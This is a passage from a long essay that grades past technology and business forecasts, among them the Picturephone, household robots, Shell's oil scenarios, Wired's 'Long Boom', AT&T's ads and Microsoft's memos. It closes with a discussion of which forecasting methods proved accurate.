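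The Picturephone's price reflected the network it needed. A picture took about 300 times as much transmission capacity as a voice, so each set used three pairs of wires, where an ordinary telephone used one, with an amplifier every mile. Young (2020) explains in *Fifty Years Into "Picturephones," CMU Revamps Original Machine With Modern Twist* that one pair carried the voice and the other two carried the compressed picture. Callers couldn't use the Picturephone over long distances.

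AT&T expected its Picturephone to have 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s. BizTech Magazine (2017) reports that Pittsburgh had 33 sets after a year and five by July 1974. AT&T had spent about $500 million on development, according to NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone*.

Few subscribers also made the service less useful. If n people have a set, the number of pairs who can call each other is

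n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

which gives 528 pairs for 33 sets and 10 pairs for five. A Pittsburgh subscriber in 1971 paid $160 a month to see any of 32 other people, all of whom he could already telephone. AT&T's historian Sheldon Hochheiser calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because nobody wants to buy first. A microwave oven has no such problem, since the first buyer can heat soup in it without waiting for the neighbours to get one. Wymbs and Schnaars (2004), in *On the persistence of lackluster demand*, drew the general lesson that inventions which depend on a complex system face more hurdles than those that stand alone.

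Historians disagree about how much people wanted the service, price aside. Hochheiser told Uenuma that people turned out not to want to be seen routinely on the telephone, and one columnist of the time worried about calls that caught her in an old bathrobe. Noll went further in *Anatomy of a failure* (1992), concluding from market research and his own experience of such systems that most customers had little need for the picture, and that neither technology nor cost had much to do with the failure. *Prospects for video telephony* (1995) countered that he had overstated the case, and predicted that people at home would mostly use video for routine social calls.

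AT&T's next attempt, the colour VideoPhone of 1992, did not settle the argument. It worked over a single ordinary telephone line without special wiring, but it showed at most ten frames a second. Digital Trends gives the price as $1,499, while NYU Poly Archives' *The Videophone 2500* gives it as $1,599.99. Buyers still had to know someone else who owned one, and AT&T had given up on it by 1995.

Later developments weakened Noll's argument about cost. People bought broadband to use the web, and laptops and phones that happened to contain cameras. Once they had these, an extra video call cost almost nothing, and their friends already had the equipment. Skype added video in 2006 and Apple introduced FaceTime in 2010, when the Pew Research Center found that 19% of American adults had tried a video call. The pandemic then made video normal for meetings and family gatherings, and Zoom told *Time*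 that it had added 100 million participants in three weeks of April 2020. Noll was right that a picture adds little to most short calls, which people still often make by voice or replace with a text message.

The sceptics' forecasts failed too. *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, which appeared after 2000, described the Picturephone as the technology of the future that "always has been, always will be". Kaempffert, Asimov and Philco-Ford better predicted what people would eventually do. Asimov's forecast was a hit and the other two came true late, mainly because he chose a date 14 or 15 years after theirs.

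### Household robots

Kaempffert predicted automatic machines in factories, but his Jane Dobson cleaned her house with a hose. Forecasters in the 1960s were more interested in household robots. In the CBS programme, Professor M. W. Thring of Queen Mary College in London showed Cronkite small models of a "domestic housemaid of the future". The finished machine would climb stairs, do all the dull routine work and put itself away in a cupboard to recharge. Its owner would give it instructions once, including not to run over the baby, and it would remember them. Cronkite suggested that such machines might be making breakfast in 2001.

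Handling household objects was harder for a robot than remembering instructions. A factory robot can repeat one movement because the same part arrives in the same position every time. A robot that clears a dinner table may have to handle a wine glass, a wet cloth and a half-eaten peach, and tomorrow's table will look different. It has to recognise each object, find a place to grip it, judge how hard to squeeze and decide where it belongs. Then it has to carry the object past a chair that somebody has just moved.

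Small error rates add up quickly in such work. Suppose a robot handles each object correctly 99% of the time and has 50 objects to put away. The chance of an evening without a mistake is

0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605

or about 60%, so the household would have a mishap roughly two evenings in five. At 99.9% per object, the chance rises to 95%, which is still a mishap every three weeks. A company that sells information can tolerate far more errors, because a video call that freezes breaks no glasses.

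Engineers who succeeded in mechanising chores mostly avoided the problem of getting a machine to recognise household objects. A washing machine doesn't have to recognise a sock, because a person collects the clothes, sorts them and puts them into a drum where the machine controls everything. A person then takes them out and folds them. Philco-Ford's kitchen avoided the problem by moving identical frozen portions between two cabinets, but somebody would still have had to fill the freezer.

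In 2026, 25 years after Cronkite's date, most household robots still clean floors or mow lawns, jobs in which they can steer around objects and rarely have to pick anything up. Manufacturers shipped about 20 million robot vacuum cleaners in 2024. More general housework robots are rare but have begun to appear, helped by neural networks that learn from recordings of people controlling robots. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, though they did not always succeed. That October the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 humanoid home robot called Neo, with deliveries planned from 2026. Staff at 1X would guide the robot remotely through chores it had not yet learned.

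### Who was going to do the housework?

These predictions gave families new equipment but kept their roles the same. Jane Dobson hoses the sofa, and Thring wanted to spare "the housewife" the jobs she disliked. Karen orders the meals and the shopping from her console, and her husband pays from his. Gizmodo's *Computer May Rule Household in 1999 A.D. (1967)* reprints a newspaper report that joked that the kitchen computer would take over from the nagging wife, because it refuses Michael a cheeseburger for exceeding his calorie limit. The *Quartz* reviewer noted that Philco-Ford could imagine families holding video conferences but not men making their own sandwiches.

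Philco-Ford did imagine that Karen had taught art in her "career years", and it assumed that machines would give her time for pottery. About 41% of American women had or wanted paid work in 1967, compared with 60% in 1999, so a mother at home on a weekday to order lunch was no longer typical. Scientific American wrote that the technology in Asimov's essay was fairly easy to foresee but human nature wasn't, and the same is true of the film.

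Time diaries, in which people record what they do through the day, show how housework actually changed. Suzanne Bianchi and colleagues, in *Is Anyone Doing the Housework?* (2000), compared American diaries from 1965 and 1995. Their figures leave out childcare:

| Hours of housework a week | 1965 | 1995 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 30.0 | 17.5 | −12.5 |
| Men | 4.9 | 10.0 | +5.1 |
| One woman and one man together | 34.9 | 27.5 | −7.4 |

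Women's housework fell by more than two-fifths as microwave ovens and dishwashers spread into millions of kitchens. But men did 5.1 more hours a week, offsetting about 40% of the time women saved, so the combined total fell by only about a fifth. Machines don't explain all of that drop, because families also had fewer children, ate out more often and cleaned less thoroughly. Women still do more housework than men, though the gap narrowed from 25 hours a week in 1965 to 7.5 in 1995.

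## How well did companies foresee the future?

Philco-Ford's film was only advertising, so the company lost nothing when American families kept their plates. But a company that uses forecasts to decide what to build can lose a lot of money. An oil company needs years to plan and build a refinery, and if demand stops growing in the meantime, it owns an expensive plant it doesn't need. In the early 1970s Royal Dutch/Shell stopped relying on forecasts for such decisions and began writing scenarios instead.

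### How Shell wrote its scenarios

*Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes how the scenario method developed at Shell, where Pierre Wack, an economist, led the work from 1971 to 1981. He thought forecasts were dangerous because they are often right. Most years resemble the year before, so managers come to trust forecasts, which then fail when a year is different. In the summer of 1981, for instance, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

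A scenario exercise replaces the single forecast with several stories:

1. Planners list the forces that will shape the business, and separate what is bound to happen from what is uncertain.
2. They choose the uncertain forces that matter most.
3. They write a consistent story for each plausible combination.
4. Managers test their plans against every story.

Wack used the Ganges to explain what he meant by "bound to happen." Anyone who knows that heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper river can predict that the water will rise at Rishikesh within two days and at Benares in about a week.

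Wack first tried scenarios at Shell's French company, borrowing the idea from Herman Kahn. He built four scenarios from two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and whether France would open its oil market. They were of little use because each pointed to an obvious strategy and the strategies conflicted. Wack concluded that planners also had to work out why governments and customers would act as they did.

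The testing step doesn't require probabilities. Suppose a company must decide whether to build a refinery now or wait, and expects these invented profits, in millions of dollars:

| Plan | Oil crisis in two years | Oil crisis in fifteen years |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | −60 | +90 |
| Wait | −10 | +50 |

The *regret* of a plan is the gap between its result and the best result available in the same story. Building now has a regret of 50 if the crisis comes soon and 0 if it comes late. Waiting has a regret of 0 if the crisis comes soon and 40 if it comes late. A manager who wants to limit the largest possible regret will wait, because 40 is less than 50. In 1973 Wack's team wrote two "phantom" stories, in which the crisis came five or fifteen years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early.

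### The oil shock of 1973

Wack's team studied the oil producers one at a time. By the late 1970s, Iran would be pumping oil faster than it found it, so its government would want higher prices more than higher output. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, so it would do better to leave oil in the ground. No producer had both ample reserves and a use for all the money. American oil production had peaked, and Japan's demand was growing by about 20% a year.

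In September 1972 the team presented six stories to Shell's top managers. In the three "A" stories, the producers restricted supply and raised prices sharply by the end of 1975, and the stories differed in how the consuming countries responded. The three "B" stories described ways of avoiding a crisis, and Wack wrote them mainly to show managers how unlikely that was. One of the "B" stories needed three miracles, the first of which was that explorers would find enough oil in every major region at once. Shell's staff gave each of the four regions a 30% chance, so if the regions were independent, the chance of success in all of them would be 0.3⁴, or less than 1%.

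The crisis came in October 1973, when war broke out between Israel and its neighbours and Arab producers cut their exports. By January 1974 the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. The "A" stories were right about who would act and why, but about two years off on the date. They would count as a miss under the 30% rule that Mullins applied to RAND's forecasts. Wack wrote that by 1973 his team was sure of the disruption but didn't know when it would come or how high prices would go.

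Most businessmen did not expect the high inflation and deep recession of the 1970s. In a Harvard Business Review survey of early 1971, which Wack reprints in part, executives expected inflation of about 4.5% a year over the decade and no recession worse than that of 1960–61. American inflation averaged about 7%, and the recession that began in 1973 was much deeper. Like Shell's planners, James Akins, the US State Department's oil expert, foresaw a crisis, and he warned of it in the journal *Foreign Affairs* in April 1973.

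### What Shell did with the scenarios

Shell's managers briefed the governments of the main consuming countries, which did little until the crisis arrived. They also asked the group's larger refining and marketing companies to test their strategies against two of the "A" scenarios. Some months later, Wack was shocked to find that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on what they had heard. In the blunter 1973 version, his team told oilfield managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and refiners that theirs was about to become a low-growth industry.

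The embargo then convinced the managers who still had doubts. Shell gave its national companies more freedom to respond, and Wack thought this helped them adjust faster. Shell (2013) wrote in its own history that its decision makers had been "mentally prepared for the worst". This is plausible for some, but by Wack's count most of the company was not preparing a year before the embargo. The clearest example of a better decision comes from 1981, when other oil companies were stockpiling after the start of the Iran–Iraq war and Shell sold its surplus before prices collapsed.

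Wack was describing his own work, and he gives no estimate of the money it saved. *Ghost in a Shell* (2020), an article in Business History Review, links oil companies' use of such methods to their need to protect their interests as producing countries gained power and Western consumers worried about the environment. If so, some scenarios were meant to persuade outsiders as well as to improve decisions inside Shell.

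### Can a scenario fail?

Planners reply that accuracy is the wrong test. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), Shell's kind of scenario planning "has never really been about predicting the future". Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* attributes the same view to Wack, who wanted to change the picture of the world that managers act on. Kees van der Heijden, another Shell planner, wrote that scenarios "made people ask the crucial questions" (quoted in WikiEducator's *A brief history*).

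Companies that plan with scenarios can fairly object to being judged by a simple hit rate. Planners who write six incompatible stories know that at least five will turn out wrong, and a company that prepared for a strike that never came did not necessarily make a mistake.

Scenario planning is hard to judge because very little would count as failure. If one of six stories resembles what happened, the planners get credit for foresight, and if none does, they can say that they made managers think. The magazine strategy+business credits Shell's team with alerting directors in advance to the crises of 1973 and 1979, the oil price collapse of 1986 and the fall of the Soviet Union, but that list doesn't show how many other stories the team told or what it missed.

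Decisions can be checked if somebody records them. A company could present scenarios to a randomly chosen half of its divisions, have every division write down its investment plans beforehand, and compare the results some years later. Shell accidentally came close to this experiment. A third of its decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios and the rest did not, so a historian with access to the accounts could compare how much unused refining and tanker capacity each group had by 1976. The centres that acted may have had better managers, but even a rough comparison would be stronger evidence than the planners' memories.

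### "The Long Boom"

Peter Schwartz, who led Shell's scenario team in the 1980s, later wrote a scenario for the public with Peter Leyden. "The Long Boom", published in the technology magazine *Wired* in July 1997, described 25 years of growth and peace, driven by new technology and open markets, and listed ten things that could spoil it. The table scores twelve claims from the main story. Most of them are quoted in two later critiques, Dunn's *The end of the Long Boom* (2022) and Karpf's *The Curse of the Long Boom*. Critics tend to quote mistakes, so the full article might score somewhat better.

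| Claim | Verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The world economy could double every dozen years | Miss | That takes about 6% a year, and growth was between 3% and 4% |
| Growth removes the American budget deficit by about 2000 | Hit | The budget was in surplus from 1998 to 2001 |
| Intel makes a chip with a billion transistors around 2010 | Hit | It did so by 2005 |
| Videophones catch on around 2005 | Late | Video calls became common after 2010 |
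| Microsoft and Disney win the struggle over digital television | Near miss | Disney became a leader in streaming, Microsoft did not |
| American policy encourages skilled immigration in the 2000s | Near miss | Congress raised the main visa limit, then let it fall in 2003 |
| Russia has a solid economy by about 2005, with little risk of reversal | Near miss | It was growing fast, but the state was taking back control |
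| Britain adopts the euro in the early 2000s | Miss | It kept the pound |
| Growth makes China more democratic | Miss | The Communist Party tightened its control |
| Electric cars end the age of oil in 2008 | Miss | Oil reached a record price that year |
| The environment is not getting much worse by 2020 | Miss | The climate kept warming |
| People reach Mars by 2020 | Miss | Only robots have landed |

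Two of the twelve predictions (17%) came true in full and on time. The budget prediction was easy because the deficit had almost disappeared when the article appeared. Dunn counts the videophone prediction as a success because Apple released the iPhone in 2007, but the first iPhone could not make video calls.

The ten spoilers are much more famous than the story. People share them online as an eerie prophecy, and Snopes' *Did Wired Mag Publish ‘Scary Accurate’ Predictions About 21st Century in 1997?* confirmed that they are genuine. Karpf writes that basically all of them happened. Leyden agrees that all ten appeared "in some form". These are the verdicts on a strict reading, up to the middle of 2022:

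| Spoiler | Verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A new cold war between China and the United States, close to a hot one | Near miss | Tariffs and technology bans, but record trade |
| New technology fails to raise productivity | Near miss | American productivity grew fast until about 2005, then slowed |
| Russia becomes a kleptocracy or a nationalist threat to Europe | Hit | It invaded Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022 |
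| European integration breaks down | Miss | The European Union grew from 15 members to 28, then lost Britain |
| Climate change disrupts food supplies and causes famines | Near miss | Food prices jumped several times, only partly because of the weather |
| Crime and terrorism make the world pull back in fear | Near miss | Terrorism did so after 2001, but crime fell in most rich countries |
| Pollution causes a dramatic rise in cancer | Miss | American death rates from cancer fell by about a third |
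| Energy prices soar and alternatives fail to appear | Near miss | Prices soared in 2008 and 2022, but wind and solar power became cheap |
| A plague kills 200 million people | Near miss | Covid-19 killed roughly 15 to 20 million by the end of 2021 |
| A cultural backlash stops progress dead | Near miss | Voters turned against trade and immigration, but progress continued |

That makes one hit, seven near misses and two misses. The list looks prophetic because readers remember the subjects and forget the details, such as the 200 million deaths. Still, Schwartz and Leyden picked subjects that mattered, and a planner who had prepared for these ten would have done well. But they did not develop any of them into an alternative scenario. Karpf points out that the 11,000-word article mentions them almost in passing, so a manager who read it had only one future to test a plan against.

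Leyden has since said that the story "pretty much played out", apart from its claims about climate and Mars. He cites the spread of the internet, China's growth and the rise in share prices. He also says that all ten spoilers happened. If so, he and Schwartz were wrong to think these events could cut the boom short. Open Culture's *How to Predict What the World Will Look Like in 2122* (2022) reports that Schwartz, too, still believes in it.

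### AT&T's "You Will"

AT&T made predictions again in 1993, a year after it launched its second unsuccessful videophone. Its television advertisements asked viewers whether they had ever done something futuristic, then told them "you will" and that AT&T would bring it to them. The advertisements gave no dates. The table lists every question from three of the advertisements.

| Have you ever... | Verdict | What happened, and who supplied it |
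|---|---|---|
| borrowed a book from thousands of miles away? | Hit | Libraries lend e-books through OverDrive and Amazon |
| crossed the country without asking for directions? | Hit | Garmin and TomTom, then Google |
| sent a fax from the beach? | Near miss | People sent emails and photographs on phones from BlackBerry and Apple |
| paid a toll without slowing down? | Hit | Road authorities, a few of which already offered it in 1993 |
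| bought concert tickets from a cash machine? | Miss | People bought them online, often from Ticketmaster |
| tucked in your baby from a phone booth? | Near miss | Parents made video calls on their own phones, using Skype or FaceTime |
| opened a door with your voice? | Near miss | Amazon and Google support such locks, but few homes have them |
| carried your medical history in your wallet? | Near miss | Clinics keep the records, and patients can read many of them on a phone |
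| attended a meeting in bare feet? | Hit | Zoom, Microsoft and Cisco |

Four of AT&T's nine predictions came true as described (44%), and four more came true in part. AT&T understood what people would want to do but often put the service on the wrong machine, such as a phone booth or a cash machine. Both were part of its own business, as it had run phone booths for decades and bought the cash-machine maker NCR in 1991. Other companies supplied nearly all the services, though many ran over AT&T's network.

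### Microsoft's memos

Luu thought that Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s foresaw the future far better than the futurists he graded. He relied on internal memos, mainly two. In *Road Kill on the Information Highway* (1993), Nathan Myhrvold, one of Microsoft's senior technologists, tried to work out which industries cheap computing and digital networks would destroy. In *The Internet Tidal Wave* (1995), Gates told Microsoft's executives that the internet was the most important development since the IBM PC of 1981. Petri's *20 Years Later* (2015) reprints Gates's memo.

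Luu did not score the memos, because he found no concrete predictions with timelines in them. He rated their general vision about as highly as that of Steve Yegge, a programmer at Amazon and later Google, whose predictions from 2004 he put at seven or eight out of nine on a generous reading and 4.5 out of nine as written. He thought the Microsoft memos more impressive because they were more ambitious, and credited their authors' technical knowledge. But both memos do contain claims that can be checked, and some have dates:

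| Claim | Verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Myhrvold: computer memory costs $1 to $2 a gigabyte by 2000 | Miss | It cost roughly $1,000 |
| Myhrvold: a typical office computer stores over 100 gigabytes around 2000 | Late | It did by about 2005 |
| Myhrvold: within 10 years, efficient online markets for many goods and securities | Hit | eBay and online stockbrokers were well established by 2003 |
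| Myhrvold: classified advertisements leave newspapers for the network | Hit | Newspapers lost most of this income after 2000 |
| Myhrvold: video rental shops disappear | Hit | Blockbuster went bankrupt in 2010 |
| Myhrvold: a network standard called ATM takes over "at every level" | Miss | Ethernet and the internet's own protocols won |
| Gates: HTML becomes the standard for presenting information | Hit | Web pages still use it |
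| Gates: "an explosion in ISDN usage" | Miss | Americans went from ordinary modems to cable and DSL |
| Gates: guaranteed network quality within three years | Miss | The public internet still doesn't offer it |
| Gates: cheap communication reaches most homes and businesses within a decade | Late | Broadband reached half of American homes in about 2007 |

Four of these ten claims were right, including only one of the five that gave dates. Myhrvold and Gates were best at predicting which businesses would suffer. They were worse at choosing between rival network technologies, even though this was close to their own field. That weakness counts against Luu's praise for their sense of which technologies would matter.

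Myhrvold's error about memory shows how sensitive such forecasts are to the assumed rate of improvement. He believed that memory became four times cheaper every 18 months. It cost about $35,000 a gigabyte in 1993, and even at his rate it would still have cost about $54 seven years later. Halving the price every 18 months, which was closer to the historical pace, gives about $1,400, not far from the real price.

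Gates's best prediction was also less bold than it looks. The web was growing fast when he wrote his memo, and he noted that Netscape already had 70% of the browser market. The 1995 Blog's *‘The Internet Tidal Wave,’ 20 years on* (2015) treats the memo as confirmation that Microsoft had been late to recognise the internet's promise.

The public knows these memos partly because the American government sued Microsoft for abusing its monopoly. The Department of Justice's *Appendix B* lists Gates's memo as trial exhibit 20, among other messages about the internet and Netscape. Government lawyers wanted to show that Microsoft's leaders had understood the threat to Windows. Memos dismissing the web would not have helped their case, so the released documents were likely to make Microsoft look perceptive. Luu says that he picked his successful predictors from memory, after every futurist on his independent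 list had done badly, and that this may have biased the comparison.

In 2007 Steve Ballmer, who succeeded Gates as Microsoft's chief executive, famously said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win "any significant market share". He guessed that Apple might get 2% or 3% of all mobile phones, and said he would rather have Microsoft's software on 60% to 80% of them. Apple's share stayed near his guess until about 2010, but Apple now sells nearly a fifth of the world's smartphones and more than half of those in the United States. Ballmer was right that software licensed to many manufacturers would run most phones, but that software was Google's Android. In 2015 Microsoft wrote off $7.6 billion on the phone business it had bought from Nokia.

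Myhrvold had warned of something like this in 1993. He expected cheap new devices to displace the PC as the PC had displaced the mainframe, and wrote that he had never known an organisation to make such a transition. Ballmer's remark is also a selected example, since nobody collects correct dismissals of phones that failed.

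## Which ways of reasoning did well, and which badly?

When Ballmer dismissed the iPhone, he had access to information as good as Gates and Myhrvold had in the 1990s. Luu concludes that inside knowledge isn't enough to predict well. He wanted to know which habits of reasoning help, because few people now forecasting 10 to 50 years ahead have a track record to check.

### Luu's diagnosis

Luu blames several habits for the futurists' poor scores, and these four matter most:

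- They don't learn from their errors. Kurzweil kept the same method from book to book while most of the predictions that Luu checked failed.
- They know the subject only superficially. Dixon rightly expected programs to stay full of bugs, but his reason was that programmers would always be busy rewriting them for new chips, which causes few bugs.
- They are too certain about growth curves.
- They treat a technology as a cure-all. Many futurists who wrote before the 1980s expected computers to solve any problem that required thought or planning. Fast computers didn't help when the housing crash of 2008 left the United States short of building workers for a decade.

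Pessimists made the same mistakes. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. When they didn't, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s", and he later denied ever making predictions.

Forecasters can learn from long-range errors if they are patient. Hanson points out in *On Futurism* (Overcoming Bias) that someone who makes 20-year forecasts at the ages of 20, 40 and 60 will have three sets of results by 80. In *Predictions Scorecard*, Brooks (2019) graded dated predictions he had published a year earlier, and said he would try to repeat this every year until the last one falls due in 2050.

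### Extending an exponential trend

Forecasters who extrapolate a trend measure how fast something has grown, assume that the rate will hold, and work out when it will reach a certain level. Kurzweil used this method to make his correct prediction about chess. Chess programs had improved steadily for years, partly because faster computers could examine more moves, and the world champion's rating was a definite level for them to reach.

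He had less success predicting the future of computing. According to Luu, Kurzweil drew a curve through data on the progress of silicon chips and one much older point from before silicon. The old point was so low that the curve had to bend upwards, and Kurzweil concluded that growth would keep accelerating. But chip engineers thought the recent rapid growth was temporary, and Luu recalls that lecturers were already teaching this to undergraduates. Single-processor speed grew by about 50% a year until the early 2000s and much more slowly afterwards.

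Suppose a forecaster believes a device will become practical once a dollar buys 837 times as much computing. He expects the computing a dollar buys to grow 40% every year. Since 1.4²⁰ ≈ 837, he predicts the device in 20 years. The table shows what happens if he is slightly wrong about the rate, or if the trend slows halfway.

| Actual growth | Improvement after 20 years | Device arrives |
|---|---|---|
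| 40% a year, as he expected | 837-fold | Year 20 |
| 35% a year | 404-fold | Year 22.4 |
| 40% for ten years, then 10% | 75-fold | Year 45.3 |

An error of five percentage points delays the device by only about two and a half years, so his prediction would still count as correct under the 30% rule that Fye and colleagues used. But the same error leaves computing less than half as good as he predicted, so a prediction of its price in year 20 would have been wrong by a factor of two. A slowdown halfway through makes both kinds of prediction badly wrong. Luu therefore thinks that a sensible forecast in 2000 would have given a range of outcomes for 2022, with substantial probability on much slower progress.

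A forecaster can predict a trend correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Dixon was roughly right about the falling price of phone lines but wrong that families would install more of them, because a mobile phone for each person met the same need better. He could have foreseen this, since he expected mobile phones to spread even faster than they did.

Dixon correctly predicted flat-rate phone calls, and Luu gave him credit for it, but his reasoning was wrong. He expected calls to become so cheap that companies would stop measuring them, because keeping the records would cost too much in comparison. This was unlikely, because a record takes far less data than the call itself. A digital telephone network uses 8,000 bytes a second to carry one person's voice, so a three-minute call takes about 1.4 million bytes, while a record of who called whom, and for how long, fits into about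 100. Phone companies still record every call.

### One big idea

Some futurists apply a single explanation to every subject. Clarke's favourite was that cheap communication would abolish distance. It led him to correctly predict that people could reach friends anywhere on Earth, but also to be wrong about commuting and cities.

Kaku reasoned that quantum physics would drive technology. He expected optical, molecular or DNA computers to make the microprocessor obsolete by 2020, while fibre optics, which he considered quantum, would survive. Fibre optics did survive, but nearly every computer still runs on microprocessors. Kaku was one of the few futurists on Luu's list who saw that progress in chips might falter, but he was wrong to be sure that a more quantum technology would keep computers improving.

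The best evidence against this style comes from Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* project, in which 284 experts gave probabilities for political and economic events, mostly one to five years ahead. Tetlock distinguished "hedgehogs", who explained most events through one big idea, from "foxes", who combined many smaller ideas and changed their minds more readily. The foxes were more accurate, and the hedgehogs did especially badly on longer-range questions in their own fields. Luu says he had written 98% of his review before reading other people's evaluations of forecasting methods, and then largely agreed with Tetlock's conclusions about what works.

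A theory about the world can also raise or lower a forecaster's score through luck. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports on 34 people who estimated in 1997 how likely it was that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Those who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave higher probabilities, and they scored worse because nobody used one in the next 25 years. But this was a single outcome, and one nuclear war would have reversed the ranking.

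### Detailed knowledge of the mechanism

Someone who understands how a thing works can see what would have to happen before a forecast about it could come true, and can check whether it is happening. But in Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields, or a simple rule that events would happen as often as they had in the past. Tetlock has written that accuracy fell towards chance about five years out, and people often quote this as proof that longer forecasts are useless. Muehlhauser looked up the figures and found a smaller decline than he had expected.

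Tetlock and colleagues later scored some long-range questions left over from the same project. Thirteen people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible changes to national borders. The table gives their Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts (lower is better).

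| Forecast, 25 years ahead | New nuclear powers | Border changes |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the subject | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| The true frequency, for every case | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| "Nothing changes" | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The third row is a demanding baseline because nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known how often such events would occur. Nuclear weapons specialists beat it easily. They gave an average probability of 72% to countries that became nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not, while the other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023) also reports that these specialists did better at any threshold a decision-maker might set for acting on a forecast.

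A 1997 forecast about nuclear weapons is an example of this knowledge. The forecaster reasoned that many countries could build a bomb but that strong pressures deterred most of them, and that sanctions were "no match for nationalist passions" in South Asia and North Korea. The forecast was that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006.

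Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage. This may be because a bomb programme takes years of work on reactors or centrifuges, which outsiders can partly see, while a border can move after a sudden war or the collapse of a government. Tetlock and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Tetlock and colleagues had a very small sample, with only fifteen nuclear specialists, who qualified by describing their own careers. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed nuclear status, so the specialists' advantage depends heavily on those three countries. The researchers also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. But participants spent only about a minute on each country, so more careful forecasts might have been better.

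### Reading trends from inside an industry

Yegge, the programmer whose 2004 predictions Luu scored at 4.5 out of nine, read a lot about software and noticed which subjects his colleagues were starting to talk about. He wrote down whatever seemed likely to grow in the next five to ten years. When he added grades to *Ten Predictions* in 2015, he gave himself full credit for predicting that somebody would make a lot of money by hosting free, openly shared web software for other people. He gave himself only 0.2 for predicting that databases built on a format called XML would overtake the usual kind by 2011. New kinds of database did become popular, but they used other designs.

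In an earlier review, Luu traced most of Yegge's wrong predictions to inertia. For example, Yegge expected Apple to sell more laptops by 2010 than its main rivals combined. Luu thought Yegge had overlooked the many companies and ordinary families who bought cheaper machines for dull reasons and never discussed them online.

Luu started working at Google in 2013, and once he could see the company's data, things that had looked like foresight from outside seemed obvious. By 2010 the data already showed that most successful applications would have to work on phones first, yet in 2016 some start-ups were still building websites that were unusable on a phone. Insiders at Google could "predict" mobile computing because their own users had already adopted it. Such data helps with forecasts of five or ten years, but much less with forecasts of thirty, because the customers and products may not exist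 yet.

Companies with such data can still misread it. Luu mentions an unnamed competitor of Google that had the same evidence about deep learning but was still well behind a decade later.

### Doing the opposite of past futurists

O'Neill, the physicist who campaigned for space settlements, spent more time than anyone else on Luu's list explaining why earlier futurists had been wrong. He thought they had overestimated social and political change and underestimated technology, most of all spaceflight. He corrected for this by predicting enormous progress in space. In 1981 he wrote that reusable vehicles of the 1990s could carry several hundred million people a year into space and back, using a fleet much smaller than the world's fleet of jet airliners, but nobody built such a fleet.

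A forecaster who corrects for other people's mistakes needs to know which way the most recent ones went. O'Neill's examples of past futurists included Jules Verne and H. G. Wells, who wrote long before the first satellite. By 1981, the error had changed from predicting too little to predicting too much. Heinlein's list for 2000 was far too ambitious, as were the writers who expected Moon colonies. The last astronauts had left the Moon in 1972.

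Heinlein used the method more successfully in 1980, when he expected the American space programme to keep shrinking. He was correcting an error he had watched happen, using recent evidence about the same programme.

### Betting against dramatic change

Bryan Caplan, an American economist, had won all 23 of his public bets when Luu reviewed them. He waits until somebody makes a confident and extreme claim, turns it into a precise bet, and usually takes the other side. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before January 2020, and he won because Britain left on 31 January 2020. The statistician Andrew Gelman calls the record impressive, but notes that Caplan was lucky with this bet and gave his opponent very favourable odds on his first. Luu expected Caplan to lose a bet on global temperatures, even though the other side had given him odds of three to one.

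Caplan's perfect record over 23 bets mostly shows that the bets were safe. If each had an independent 88% chance of success, he would win all 23 about one time in twenty, so his average chance was probably higher. Most of the bets were at even odds, though, so somebody else thought the opposite outcome at least as likely. His record is good evidence that he can recognise overconfidence in others, but it gives little idea of what the future will be like. Luu points out that Caplan's method can't forecast a big change until that change is already very likely.

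Safe predictions score well because most things that could happen in a given period don't. In Tetlock and colleagues' study, the answer was "yes" for only 5 of the 42 nuclear questions with a 25-year horizon. Those 5 questions covered three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, because some countries appeared in both years. Somebody who answered "no" every time would have been right 88% of the time but would have missed all three. The specialists got better Brier scores by giving those cases high probabilities.

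Betting on the status quo also becomes riskier as the horizon grows. If an event has a constant probability f of happening in each period, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

If an event has a constant 20% chance of happening in any five-year period, it has a 36% chance of happening within ten years and a 67% chance within twenty-five. Someone who bets against it at even odds should expect to win over five years and lose over twenty-five. Most of Tetlock's forecasters raised their probabilities too little as the period lengthened, though the nuclear specialists came closest to this calculation.

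### Is it the style or the subject?

Luu's comparison can't separate a futurist's style from other things that affect accuracy. He also chose his successful predictors from memory, though he argues that Yegge wasn't merely lucky, because Yegge stayed accurate after Luu first noticed him and was often right for the reasons he gave. But nine predictions are so few that someone who is right only one time in five would still get at least four of them right about 9% of the time.

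Accuracy depended heavily on the subject of the forecast. Kott and Perconti gave the 81 military forecasts for 2020 an average mark of 0.76, where 1 means entirely true. The 38 forecasts about sensors, communications and other information technology averaged 0.87, and the 43 about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. They calculated that so large a gap was unlikely to arise by chance. Albright's judges had found the same pattern in Kahn and Wiener's list.

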